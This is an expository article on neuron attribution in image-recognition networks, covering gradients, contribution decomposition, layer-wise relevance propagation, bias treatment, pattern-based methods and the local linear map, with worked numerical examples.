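# Tracing a neuron's activation back to image regions through the local linear map

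## Activations, gradients and heatmaps in an image network

An image-recognition network turns a photograph into scores by passing it through a stack of layers, each made of many small arithmetic units. Some units give a high output when the photograph contains lettering, others when it contains a dog's face or a patch of grass. A unit with a high output is said to fire, and researchers often want to know which parts of the photograph made it fire. To find out, they use attribution methods, which give a number to every pixel or larger patch of the photograph. They usually display these numbers as a heatmap, an image in which red commonly marks regions that raised the unit's output and blue marks regions that lowered it.

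Looking only at the photographs on which a unit fires can mislead. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) presents the nine image patches that produced the highest outputs for each of a sample of feature detectors in a trained network. For one detector in the fifth layer, the nine patches seem to have little in common. When Zeiler and Fergus traced the outputs back to pixels, they found that the detector was responding to grass in the background, not to the objects in front.

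### The parts of a convolutional network

Most of the early work on attribution concerns convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors across the image. The network that Zeiler and Fergus used for many of their experiments is a convenient example. Its input is a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel, one for each colour. Its first layer has 96 filters, each made up of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers called weights and one more number called the bias. The network places a filter over a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products and the bias. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation.

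One filter at one place is a unit, also known as a neuron. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, write its arithmetic in three short equations. Let $x_i$ be the output of a lower unit $i$ (or a pixel value, in the first layer), $w_{ij}$ the weight that carries it to unit $j$, and $b_j$ the bias of unit $j$. Then

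$$z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j).$$

Each product $z_{ij}$ is a contribution. The sum $z_j$ is the unit's pre-activation, and the unit's output $x_j$ is its activation. The function $g$ is the nonlinearity. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $g(t) = \max(0, t)$, which keeps positive values and sets negative values to zero.

Suppose a unit has three inputs with values 3, 1 and 0, weights 0.5, −1 and 4, and a bias of 0.25. The contributions are 1.5, −1 and 0, the pre-activation is 0.75, and the activation is also 0.75. With a bias of −1, the pre-activation would be −0.5 and the activation would be zero.

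A layer applies every filter at every location, so its activations form a block. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes this block as a cube in which two axes give the location in the image and the third gives the detector. A position is one cell of the spatial grid and holds one activation per detector. A channel is one detector across all positions. In the specimen network, max pooling follows the filters and keeps only the largest activation in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and a further step rescales contrast across channels. The output has 55 × 55 positions and 96 channels, or 290,400 activations, although all the units of one channel share the same 147 weights and one bias.

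A unit's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. For a first-layer unit before pooling, this is the 7 × 7 patch under the filter. A cell after pooling draws on a 3 × 3 block of filter placements spaced two pixels apart, so its receptive field is 11 × 11 pixels. A 3 × 3 filter over the pooled grid, whose cells are four pixels apart, would cover 19 × 19 pixels. The receptive field limits which pixels can account for an activation, but it grows with each layer, so the limit is loose for units high in the network. Their fields contain every pixel that could affect them in any photograph, not just those that did in this one.

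The grid comes to an end near the top. The last convolutional layer in the specimen network delivers 6 × 6 positions with 256 channels, 9,216 numbers in all, and the layers after it are fully connected: each unit there has a weight for every output below it. The network finishes with one score per class, the logit, and a softmax function that converts the logits $S_c$ into probabilities,

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

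Explaining a class's logit is different from explaining its softmax probability, because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the class with the higher logit has a probability of 0.73. If the other logit falls to 0, that probability rises to 0.88, although the class's own logit is still 2. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated images to maximise a class's logit, because an optimiser can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' logits. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less distinct. Bach and colleagues also left out the softmax when they explained a network that classifies handwritten digits.

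### The gradient

The derivative of a score $S$ with respect to an input $x_i$, written $\partial S / \partial x_i$, is how much $S$ changes per unit change in $x_i$, when the change is very small and all other inputs stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each input.

The derivatives of a weighted sum with respect to its inputs are the weights. In the three-input unit above, the gradient of the pre-activation is (0.5, −1, 4), so raising the last input from 0 to 0.1 raises the pre-activation from 0.75 to 1.15. Both values are positive, so the ReLU passes on the whole change. With a bias of −1, the same change in input raises the pre-activation from −0.5 to −0.1. The activation stays at zero, so its gradient is zero.

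In a deep network no fixed weight connects a pixel to a class score, and the gradient differs from one photograph to the next. Simonyan and colleagues put the matter as a local approximation. Near a given image $I_0$,

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left. \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} \right|_{I_0},$$

so that $w$ does for this one image, and for images very close to it, what the weights do in a linear model. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the derivatives for training, finds all the entries of $w$ in one backward pass. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph there are 150,528 of them. The approximation is good for small changes. Painting out half the picture is not a small change, and the gradient may predict its effect badly.

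### Activity, sensitivity and contribution

"Which parts of the photograph matter to this unit?" can mean at least three things, and confusing them has caused a good deal of misunderstanding in the literature. An example about money from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) helps to distinguish them. A simple model forecasts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The person has put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, so the forecast is 115,000 dollars. Suppose the person also has 200,000 dollars in a safe, $x_3$, which the model gives a weight of zero.

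| | Amount held (activity) | Change in forecast per extra dollar (sensitivity) | Part of the forecast it supplies (contribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 100,000 | 1.05 | 105,000 |
| $x_2$ | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| $x_3$ | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |

The largest value in each column is in a different row. The safe holds the most money, an extra dollar raises the forecast most in $x_2$, and $x_1$ contributes most to the forecast. Only the contributions add up to the forecast. The paper mistakenly gives the contribution of $x_2$ as 1,000 dollars, but its total requires 10,000.

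The same three columns exist for any layer of a network. The activations show what the detectors found and where. The gradient of a score in a higher layer shows how small changes in the activations would change that score. In the linear case, the products of the two show how much each activation contributed to the score. Olah and colleagues make this distinction when discussing how to group units for display. Grouping by activations summarises what the network detected, grouping by gradients what would change its behaviour, and grouping by attributions what caused its behaviour.

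Strong activity in a region is poor evidence that a class score came from there. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over three test photographs. At each position they recorded the total activation of the channel that had fired most strongly in the fifth layer, and the probability of the correct class. On a picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both. On a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability fell most when the square covered a wheel. On a picture with several objects, the strongest channel responded to human faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. Three photographs are little evidence of how often this happens, but Zeiler and Fergus give a general explanation, which is that the classifier uses many channels and the most active one may carry little weight for the class in question.

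A score can also be highly sensitive to regions that did not produce it. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, show a photograph of a scooter in which the empty street has large derivatives. The street contains no evidence of a scooter, but its derivatives are large because painting scooter-like shapes onto it would raise the score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) therefore describes such a map as showing which pixels would have to change to make the image look more or less like the class.

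Researchers disagree about how to measure a pixel's importance even when the score is linear. Simonyan and colleagues consider it easy to see that the magnitude of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. Samek and colleagues object that a weight describes only how the classifier reacts to a feature, whereas a relevant feature should also be present in the picture. They therefore score a pixel by $x_p w_p$ rather than by $|w_p|$ or $w_p^2$. Most of them had also worked on the 2015 decomposition method, so they were not neutral, but their argument is persuasive for the question of what made a unit fire, because an input of zero adds nothing to the sum, however large its weight. Someone looking for the smallest change that would flip a decision needs the weight instead of the product.

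Totals give another reason to use the product. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that squared derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at that point. In the investment example, this total is about 101, which doesn't explain why the forecast is 115,000.

Contributions also have a weakness, because they depend on where zero lies. If a hidden detector outputs zero after a ReLU, we can reasonably read this as "feature not found". A pixel value of zero has no such fixed meaning. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average image from every photograph before training, so a zero in their network means average brightness at that place, not black. In one experiment, Bach and colleagues rescaled the pixels of handwritten digits to run from −1 for white to 1 for black, so that blank paper could count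 as evidence. If white were zero, a blank pixel's contribution would always be zero. Blank paper should count because part of what makes a stroke a "1" is that no horizontal bar leaves its top, which would make it a "7".

Researchers use the terms in this area inconsistently. Simonyan and colleagues called a map of derivative magnitudes a "saliency map", but *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reserves "saliency" for methods that multiply by the input and classes plain gradients as "sensitivity". "Local" and "global" are even more confusing. For Ancona and colleagues, a local attribution describes the effect of tiny changes around an input, and a global one describes the whole effect of a feature compared with a baseline. In Mumuni and Mumuni's survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a local explanation concerns one prediction and a global one concerns the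 model's general behaviour. The 105,000 dollars from $x_1$ are therefore a global attribution in Ancona and colleagues' usage but a local explanation in the survey's.

### Class scores and hidden units

The number to be explained is usually the logit of a class, but a hidden unit also computes a function of the image, so the definitions of activity, sensitivity and contribution above apply to it too. Simonyan and colleagues note that gradient-based techniques apply to units in any layer. Zeiler and Fergus mostly explained hidden units. They picked one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and projected what remained down to the pixels.

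Contributions can also come from hidden units instead of pixels. Olah and colleagues worked with GoogLeNet, an image classifier with channels that respond to features such as floppy ears and dog snouts. They asked how much detecting a floppy ear at a certain position had added to the score for "labrador retriever", and also traced hidden units to positions and channels in the layers below them. They distrusted pixels because a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours, and its value changes with brightness and contrast even when the object stays the same. Mumuni and Mumuni raise a similar objection to linear models on images. They say that a single pixel gives no useful clue to the decision, and that noise too faint for a viewer to notice can alter the explanation.

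The distance between layers also affects attribution. When inputs interact, the share credited to each can depend on the order in which we imagine switching them on. Olah and colleagues concede that this might undermine attribution across a whole network, but they don't see it as a problem between adjacent layers, where the mapping is essentially linear.

### The first methods

The two earliest techniques for large image networks appeared in late 2013. In November, Zeiler and Fergus published deconvolution maps, which run a network's filters in reverse from a chosen activation to the pixels. Zeiler and others had introduced the underlying method in 2011 to learn features without labels. In December, Simonyan and colleagues published gradient maps, citing a 2010 precursor that had applied derivatives to Bayesian classification. They observed that deconvolution and the gradient differ only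 in how they treat the ReLU.

Pixel-wise decomposition followed in July 2015, when Bach and colleagues asked for pixel scores that add up, at least approximately, to the classifier's output, with positive values for evidence for the class and negative values for evidence against it. They called their main procedure layer-wise relevance propagation. The idea of splitting a prediction into a sum of terms was older, and Samek and colleagues list examples from 2006 and 2013. Sources differ on who first multiplied the gradient by the input. Ancona and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and others, while *The elephant in the interpretability room* credits a 2015 paper by Denil and others.

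## Splitting one unit's activation among the positions below it

A unit in a convolutional layer takes its inputs from a small block of positions in the layer below, and from every channel at each of those positions. Its pre-activation is a sum over all these inputs, so we can sort the terms by position and add them up. Let $a_i$ be the activation of lower unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$, and $b_j$ the bias. Each lower unit is one channel $c$ at one position $p$, so

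$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j = \sum_p C_p + b_j, \qquad C_p = \sum_c a_{p,c}\, w_{p,c \to j}.$$

$C_p$ is the contribution of position $p$ to the unit.

### A worked example

Suppose a unit draws on four positions with two channels each, A and B, and has a bias of −2.

| Position | Activations (A, B) | Weights (A, B) | Contributions (A, B) | Position total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 |
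| 2 | 0, 3 | −1, 1 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | 4, −1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The totals add up to 7, the bias lowers this to 5, and the ReLU passes the 5 on. A heatmap of the totals would show positions 2 and 3 equally bright, position 1 faint and position 4 blank.

Position 4 is blank because its active channel, A, has a weight of zero, and channel B, whose weight is as large as any in the filter, is inactive there. A map of activity would rank position 4 equal to position 1, and a map of weights would rank it among the strongest. Koh, Samek and colleagues (2016), in *Object Boundary Detection and Classification with Image-level Labels*, call the product of weight and input the natural decomposition of a linear mapping. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives the same product from axioms, as a local attribution for linear regression. The same framework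 also yields the weight alone as a global attribution, so the axioms don't determine which of the two someone should use.

A position's total is exactly how much the pre-activation falls when we set the activations at that position to zero. Doing this at position 2 lowers the pre-activation by 3, from 5 to 2. Doing it at positions 2 and 3 together lowers the pre-activation by 6, to −1, but the ReLU turns this into zero, so the activation falls by only 5. The totals therefore give the exact drop in the activation only as long as the pre-activation stays positive.

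### What the sum over channels hides

At position 3, channel A adds 4 and channel B subtracts 1, for a total of 3. Position 2 has the same total, but all of it comes from B. If B's activation at position 3 had been 4 instead of 1, the two large contributions would have cancelled, and the position would have looked as blank as position 4.

We can also add the same eight contributions over positions, which gives 5 for channel A and 2 for channel B. This shows which channel mattered but not where. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes both kinds of sum as extremely lossy, but there are too many units to look at each one separately. A single unit with a 3 × 3 filter over 256 channels receives 2,304 contributions.

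Adding magnitudes instead of signed values would show contributions that otherwise cancel. Position 3 would get 5 instead of 3, but the totals would then add up to 9, which the unit does not compute. Koh and colleagues compared such summaries for the three colour channels of a pixel, using heatmaps from an image classifier to find object outlines. With gradients, the signed sum had an average precision of 22.0 and the Euclidean norm 18.8. With deconvolution, they had 22.9 and 21.9. The negated sum did best with both methods, at 22.5 for gradients and 25.0 for deconvolution. This ranking is weak evidence about which summary best describes the classifier, because the same paper found that outlines were not what the classifier relied on most.

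### The proportional rule

Often the unit is only a step on the way down from a class score. It then carries some share of that score, its relevance $R_j$, which may differ from its activation. Bach and colleagues pass this share down in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \, \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}.$$

The quantity $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the message from unit $j$ to its input $i$. If we explain the example unit, $R_j$ is its activation, 5. The four positions contributed 1, 3, 3 and 0 to a total of 7, so they receive about 0.71, 2.14, 2.14 and 0. Within position 3, channel A receives about 2.86 and channel B about −0.71.

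Now suppose the unit counts against a class and has a relevance of −7. The positions receive −1, −3, −3 and 0, while channel B at position 3 receives +1. Channel B counts as evidence for the class there because it reduced the activation of a unit that was lowering the class score.

When contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum produces messages much larger than the relevance being shared. With contributions of 4 and −3.9 and a relevance of 1, the messages are 40 and −39. Bach and colleagues offer variants of the rule that limit the size of these messages.

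### Conservation and its limits

The proportional rule meets a condition that Bach and colleagues place on every layer of the network, and which they liken to a conservation law:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score being explained, $l$ is the layer index, and the last sum runs over the input pixels. The equality holds if the messages each unit sends down add up to its relevance, and each lower unit's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from above. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares this to Kirchhoff's first law, which says that the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

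Conservation fixes the total but says very little about where it goes. A map that put all 5 units of relevance on position 4 would satisfy it. Bach and colleagues give a less obvious counterexample, which shares out the score of a linear classifier by the absolute size of each term. In the notation used here, leaving aside the case where all terms are zero,

$$R_i = f(x)\,\frac{|a_i w_i|}{\sum_h |a_h w_h|}.$$

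In the worked example, the absolute contributions add up to 9, so the positions receive 0.56, 1.67, 2.78 and 0, which again sum to 5. But channel B at position 3 now receives +0.56, although it lowered the activation. This formula gives every nonzero input the same sign as the score, so a map of a positive score could never show evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many classification problems.

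They suggest adding further constraints, for example that a larger contribution should receive at least as much relevance as a smaller one. Their formal version compares only positive contributions, however, and the absolute-value map satisfies it. They acknowledge that their definition is a set of constraints that different algorithms can meet with different results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat the conservation rule as one of five choices that define an attribution method, and conclude that no such method is free of assumptions. A correct total helps check the arithmetic, but only the rule that divided the total can justify a particular map.

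### Where the bias goes

The example's contributions add up to 7, but its activation is 5 because the unit also has a bias of −2, which belongs to no position. To make the map add up to 5, one has to assign the bias to one or more positions.

| Treatment of the bias | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Separate bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as its own term | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
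| Spread equally over the inputs | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | none |
| Spread in proportion to contributions | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0 | none |

Bach and colleagues use the equal spread when they decompose a linear classifier, giving each of $V$ inputs $b/V$. With eight inputs, each gets −0.25, so position 4 gets a negative share although nothing there affected the unit. The result also depends on how many inputs we count. Adding a fifth position with zero weights to the filter doesn't change what the unit computes, but each position's share of the bias goes from −0.5 to −0.4.

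The proportional rule leaves position 4 at zero and keeps the ranking, but it fails when the bias is large compared with the contributions. For example, if a unit has a bias of 3 and a single input that contributes −1, its activation is 2. The rule gives the input $2 \times (-1)/(-1) = 2$, which is the whole activation, even though the input lowered the activation.

Bach and colleagues also state the rule with the full pre-activation $z_j$, bias included, in the denominator. The messages then add up to

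$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

For the worked example this is $5 \times 1.4 = 7$. The inputs keep their original contributions, and the bias accounts for the missing −2. Ancona and colleagues also include the bias in the denominator when they prove results about the method, so that it can receive part of the relevance. This seems better for locating what drove a unit, since the bias is the same for every photograph and can't be traced to a region in any of them. The drawback is that the heatmap no longer adds up to the score, and the gap can build up over many layers. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) mentions that training the network with all biases set to zero avoids this.

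Software packages also differ on this point. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes a network with one input of 1, one weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, whose output is 0.75. When a rule that separates positive from negative contributions is set to use only the positive ones, innsight gives the input a relevance of 0.75, while another package, innvestigate, gives it 1. According to the paper, innvestigate probably includes the negative bias in the positive part of the calculation.

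### Contribution and signal

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes attribution between adjacent layers as "on firm grounding", since the order of switching on the inputs hardly matters there. In the worked example, the order has no effect on the pre-activation, to which position 2 always adds 3, but it has some effect on the activation. Switching on positions 1, 2 and 3 in that order raises the activation by 0, 2 and 3, because the negative bias cancels all of position 1's contribution and part of position 2's. In the reverse order, position 3 adds 1, position 2 adds 3 and position 1 adds 1.

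*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also allows that there may be "technicalities about correlated inputs". Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, had already argued that correlated inputs are a serious problem, even for a single linear unit. They split the data into a signal, which carries information about the desired output $y$, and a distractor, which carries none. Their example has two inputs,

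$$x_1 = y + \varepsilon, \qquad x_2 = \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the distractor. The weights $w = (1, -1)$ recover $y$ perfectly, because the second input cancels the disturbance in the first. We might think of $x_1$ as the brightness of an object and $x_2$ as the brightness of the wall behind it, both measured relative to an average, with $\varepsilon$ as the lighting in the room. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a model uses the background of an image to correct for lighting.

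Let $y = 1$ and vary only the lighting.

| Distractor $\varepsilon$ | Inputs ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Contributions | Output | Contributions of the signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 4, −3 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| −3 | −2, −3 | −2, 3 | 1 | 1, 0 |

The output and the object are the same in all three rows, but the contributions change completely. In the last row, all the positive contributions come from the wall. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that in such a case a model using only $x_2$ could not do better than chance. "Suppressor variable" is an older statistical name for an input like $x_2$, which helps a prediction only by removing noise from another input.

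Kindermans and colleagues write the general problem as $w \odot x = w \odot s + w \odot d$, where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, $s$ is the signal and $d$ is the distractor. The distractor terms cancel when the unit sums its weighted inputs, but not when we display the terms separately. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of heatmaps made with the proportional rule to these terms. The weights are also a poor guide to the signal because they depend on the distractor. If the wall reflected twice as much of the lighting, so that $x_2 = 2\varepsilon$, the best weights would be (1, −0.5), although the signal had not changed.

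Kindermans and colleagues conclude from this that existing methods don't give the correct explanation even for a linear model. That conclusion is too strong if the question is what made the unit fire. With $\varepsilon = 3$, replacing the wall's value by 0 would raise the output from 1 to 4, so the unit does depend on the wall, and a contribution of −3 describes that dependence accurately. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) distinguishes a loan applicant, who wants to know why the model made its prediction, from a scientist, who wants to know which features are truly related to the outcome. Contributions answer the applicant's question. *cc-Shapley* (2026) recognises that suppressors can mislead, but also notes that a model's performance may depend on interactions that no variable shows on its own.

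The objection does limit what we can infer from a bright region. *Feature salience* (2026) considers a model that uses a watermark purely to remove unwanted variation. The watermark can receive a high attribution even though it carries no information about the class. Attribution alone can't distinguish this model from one that has learned a shortcut, recognising the class by its watermark. Similarly, a high contribution from a patch of background shows that the unit used the patch, but not that it had learned to detect what is in it.

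### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

To recover the signal, Kindermans and colleagues estimate it from data. They look for a direction $a$, the pattern, such that $a\,y$ accounts for everything in the inputs that varies with the unit's output. For a linear unit the solution is

$$a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the output. If lighting and object vary independently, $x_1$ has a covariance of $\sigma_y^2$ with $y$ and $x_2$ has a covariance of zero. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), and $w \odot a\,y$ gives (1, 0) in every row of the table. Neuroimaging researchers had used the same formula since 2014.

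With a ReLU, the weights need to cancel distractors only when the unit is active, so Kindermans and colleagues estimate one pattern from inputs that make the pre-activation positive and another from the rest. Both of their methods then run an ordinary backward pass with the weights replaced. PatternNet uses the positive pattern $a_+$ to produce an image of the estimated signal, while PatternAttribution uses $w \odot a_+$ to produce a heatmap.

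They tested the idea on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, using 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. For each unit, they subtracted the estimated signal from the inputs and measured how well a linear readout could still predict the unit's output from the remainder. Above the first layer, estimating the signal with the unit's own weights removed little more of the predictive information than using random directions did, while using the learned patterns removed much more. They had derived the patterns from this same criterion, so the patterns' success is less surprising than the weights' failure.

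A second test replaced patches of 9 × 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the patches that each heatmap ranked highest, and measured how fast the class probability fell. It fell fastest, by a large margin, with PatternAttribution. The linear pattern solves the two-input example perfectly, but here it did worse than the product of weight and input. Evidently, removing distractors with the linear formula was not enough in a deep network, and PatternAttribution did better because it treats active units separately.

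*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reports a more serious fault in PatternAttribution. Sixt et al. replaced the parameters of trained networks with random ones, starting at the last layer. This should have changed the PatternAttribution map, because the last layer determines the class scores, but in their illustration only the map's sign flipped. They attribute this to the covariance formula, which pulls a layer's patterns towards the direction in which its inputs vary most. After several layers, the backward pass ends up in nearly the same direction wherever it began. They could not prove that this must happen for PatternAttribution, but their measurements on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 suggest that it does.

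In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) report that the two pattern methods also have weaknesses on artificial images with non-linear classes and known suppressors. Their replacement, PatternLocal, fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, then applies the covariance idea to that model using nearby training examples, which avoids the layer-by-layer pass. PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods they tried on those images, but it requires representative training data with enough examples close to the input.

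## Going through many layers: the local linear map and gradient times input

Splitting a unit's pre-activation into contributions shows which lower units drove it, but those units depend on units further down. If every layer only computed weighted sums, we could multiply all the weight matrices and get a single weight from each pixel to the unit. The ReLUs between the layers prevent this in general, but for any one photograph each ReLU is either on or off. Once we know which ones are on, we can again multiply through the layers to get these weights for that photograph.

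### ReLUs as masks

Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, write each ReLU layer as a matrix product. Let $h_{l-1}$ be the list of activations entering layer $l$, $W_l$ the layer's weights and $b_l$ its biases. Then

$$h_l = D_l\,(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l),$$

where the mask $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit whose pre-activation is positive and a 0 for every other unit. The masks differ from one photograph to the next. *FaCT* (2025) therefore calls the ReLU "dynamic-linear", meaning that it multiplies its input by numbers that themselves depend on the input.

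For a network with two hidden layers and the output $y = w^\top h_2 + b_{\text{out}}$, substituting one layer into the next gives

$$y = w^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1\, x \;+\; w^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + w^\top D_2 b_2 + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Only the first term contains $x$. The others are biases, each multiplied by the weights and masks above it. With $L$ hidden layers the result has the same form,

$$f(x) = J(x)\,x + c(x), \qquad J(x) = w^\top D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1,$$

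where $c(x)$ collects all the bias terms. This is the local linear map. It reproduces the network's output exactly for every input that produces the same masks. Within that set of inputs $J$ and $c$ don't change, so $J$ is also the gradient of the output, and an ordinary backward pass computes it without any need to build the matrices. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* states the result as a theorem: a deep ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and in each region it is a linear model with its own coefficients and its own constant.

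Other common layers fit into the same product. Sixt and colleagues note that a convolution is a matrix multiplication. They also note that a residual block, which adds its input to the output of its inner layers, contributes a factor of $I + G$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $G$ holds the derivatives of the inner layers. Max pooling selects one of its inputs, so it acts as another mask. To explain a hidden unit instead of a class score, we stop at the unit's layer and use the unit's incoming weights in place of $w$.

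### A network with two inputs

A network with two inputs and three hidden units is small enough to work through completely:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2 + 0.5), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 + 1),$$

$$y = 3h_1 + 4h_2 - h_3.$$

At $x = (2, 1)$ the pre-activations are 1, −0.5 and 2. The second unit is off, the activations are 1, 0 and 2, and the output is $3 - 2 = 1$. Leaving out the inactive unit, we get

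$$y = 3(x_1 - x_2) - (x_2 + 1) = 3x_1 - 4x_2 - 1.$$

So $J = (3, -4)$ and $c = -1$, and the output of 1 splits into 6 from $x_1$, −4 from $x_2$ and −1 from the bias.

We can also find these coefficients by multiplying the active weights along the paths from input to output. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) does this in a method built on the same local linear model.

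| Path | Product of weights | Starting value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1 \to y$ | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 | 6 |
| $x_2 \to h_1 \to y$ | −1 × 3 = −3 | 1 | −3 |
| $x_2 \to h_3 \to y$ | 1 × −1 = −1 | 1 | −1 |
| bias of $h_3 \to y$ | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The paths through $h_2$ contribute nothing, because its mask is zero. The two paths from $x_2$ add up to −4.

The attribution method gradient times input multiplies each input by its derivative, $R_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, which here gives (6, −4). These products are the terms of the local map's linear part. A photograph has three such products per pixel, one for each colour, and Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) added them up to get one score per pixel in *Not Just A Black Box*.

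As in a single layer, an input's credit depends on where its zero lies. Suppose we measure the first input as $x_1' = x_1 - 2$ and adjust the biases of $h_1$ and $h_2$ so that the network computes the same function. The input's value is now 0, so gradient times input gives it no credit, and its earlier credit of 6 moves into the constant, which becomes 5. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports this effect on handwritten digits. Two networks gave identical outputs, one for pixels running from 0 to 1 and the other for pixels running from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps were identical, but their gradient-times-input maps differed.

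### The same numbers layer by layer

The proportional rule for sharing out a unit's relevance gives the same result if the bias gets its own share. At the output, the contributions are 3 from $h_1$, 0 from $h_2$ and −2 from $h_3$. They add up to the score of 1, so they are also the three units' relevances.

One layer down, $h_1$ has a pre-activation of $2 - 1 = 1$. It passes $3 \times 2/1 = 6$ to $x_1$ and $3 \times (-1)/1 = -3$ to $x_2$. The third unit has a pre-activation of 2, half from $x_2$ and half from its bias, so it passes −1 to each. The totals are 6 for $x_1$, −4 for $x_2$ and −1 for the bias.

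Shrikumar and colleagues showed why the two procedures agree. Let $i$, $j$ and $k$ be units in three successive layers, with $k$ at the top. An active unit's activation $a_j$ equals its pre-activation, bias included, so the proportional rule divides by $a_j$. Applying the rule twice gives

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\,\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\,R_k = a_i \Big(\sum_j w_{ij} w_{jk}\Big)\frac{R_k}{a_k}.$$

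The sum runs over the active units $j$, since inactive ones receive no relevance. The first step down multiplies by $a_j$ and the second divides by it, so the intermediate activation cancels. If the relevance at the top is the activation being explained, $R_k = a_k$, the last fraction is 1. This leaves $a_i$ times the sum of the weight products over all active paths, and that sum is the derivative of $a_k$ with respect to $a_i$. With more layers, the intermediate activations cancel in the same way.

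Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence by induction, which makes the conditions easier to see. Suppose that every unit $j$ in a layer has the relevance $a_j\,\partial S/\partial a_j$, where $S$ is the score. The rule then gives each unit $i$ in the layer below

$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}.$$

Backpropagation uses the slope of the nonlinearity, $g'(z_j)$, where this formula uses the ratio $a_j/z_j$. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't, so the two are equal. The result requires that ReLUs be the only nonlinearities, that the denominator include the bias, and that the small constant $\epsilon$, which implementations often add to the denominator for stability, be negligible.

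Each condition matters. If we leave the bias out of the denominator in the example, $h_3$ passes its whole −2 to $x_2$, which ends up with −5 instead of −4. If the hidden units use a sigmoid, $g(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the ratio differs widely from the slope. At $z = 2$ the ratio is 0.44 and the slope is 0.10. At $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the slope is never more than 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the proportional rule failed to produce meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoids, and they suspect that these very large ratios are the cause.

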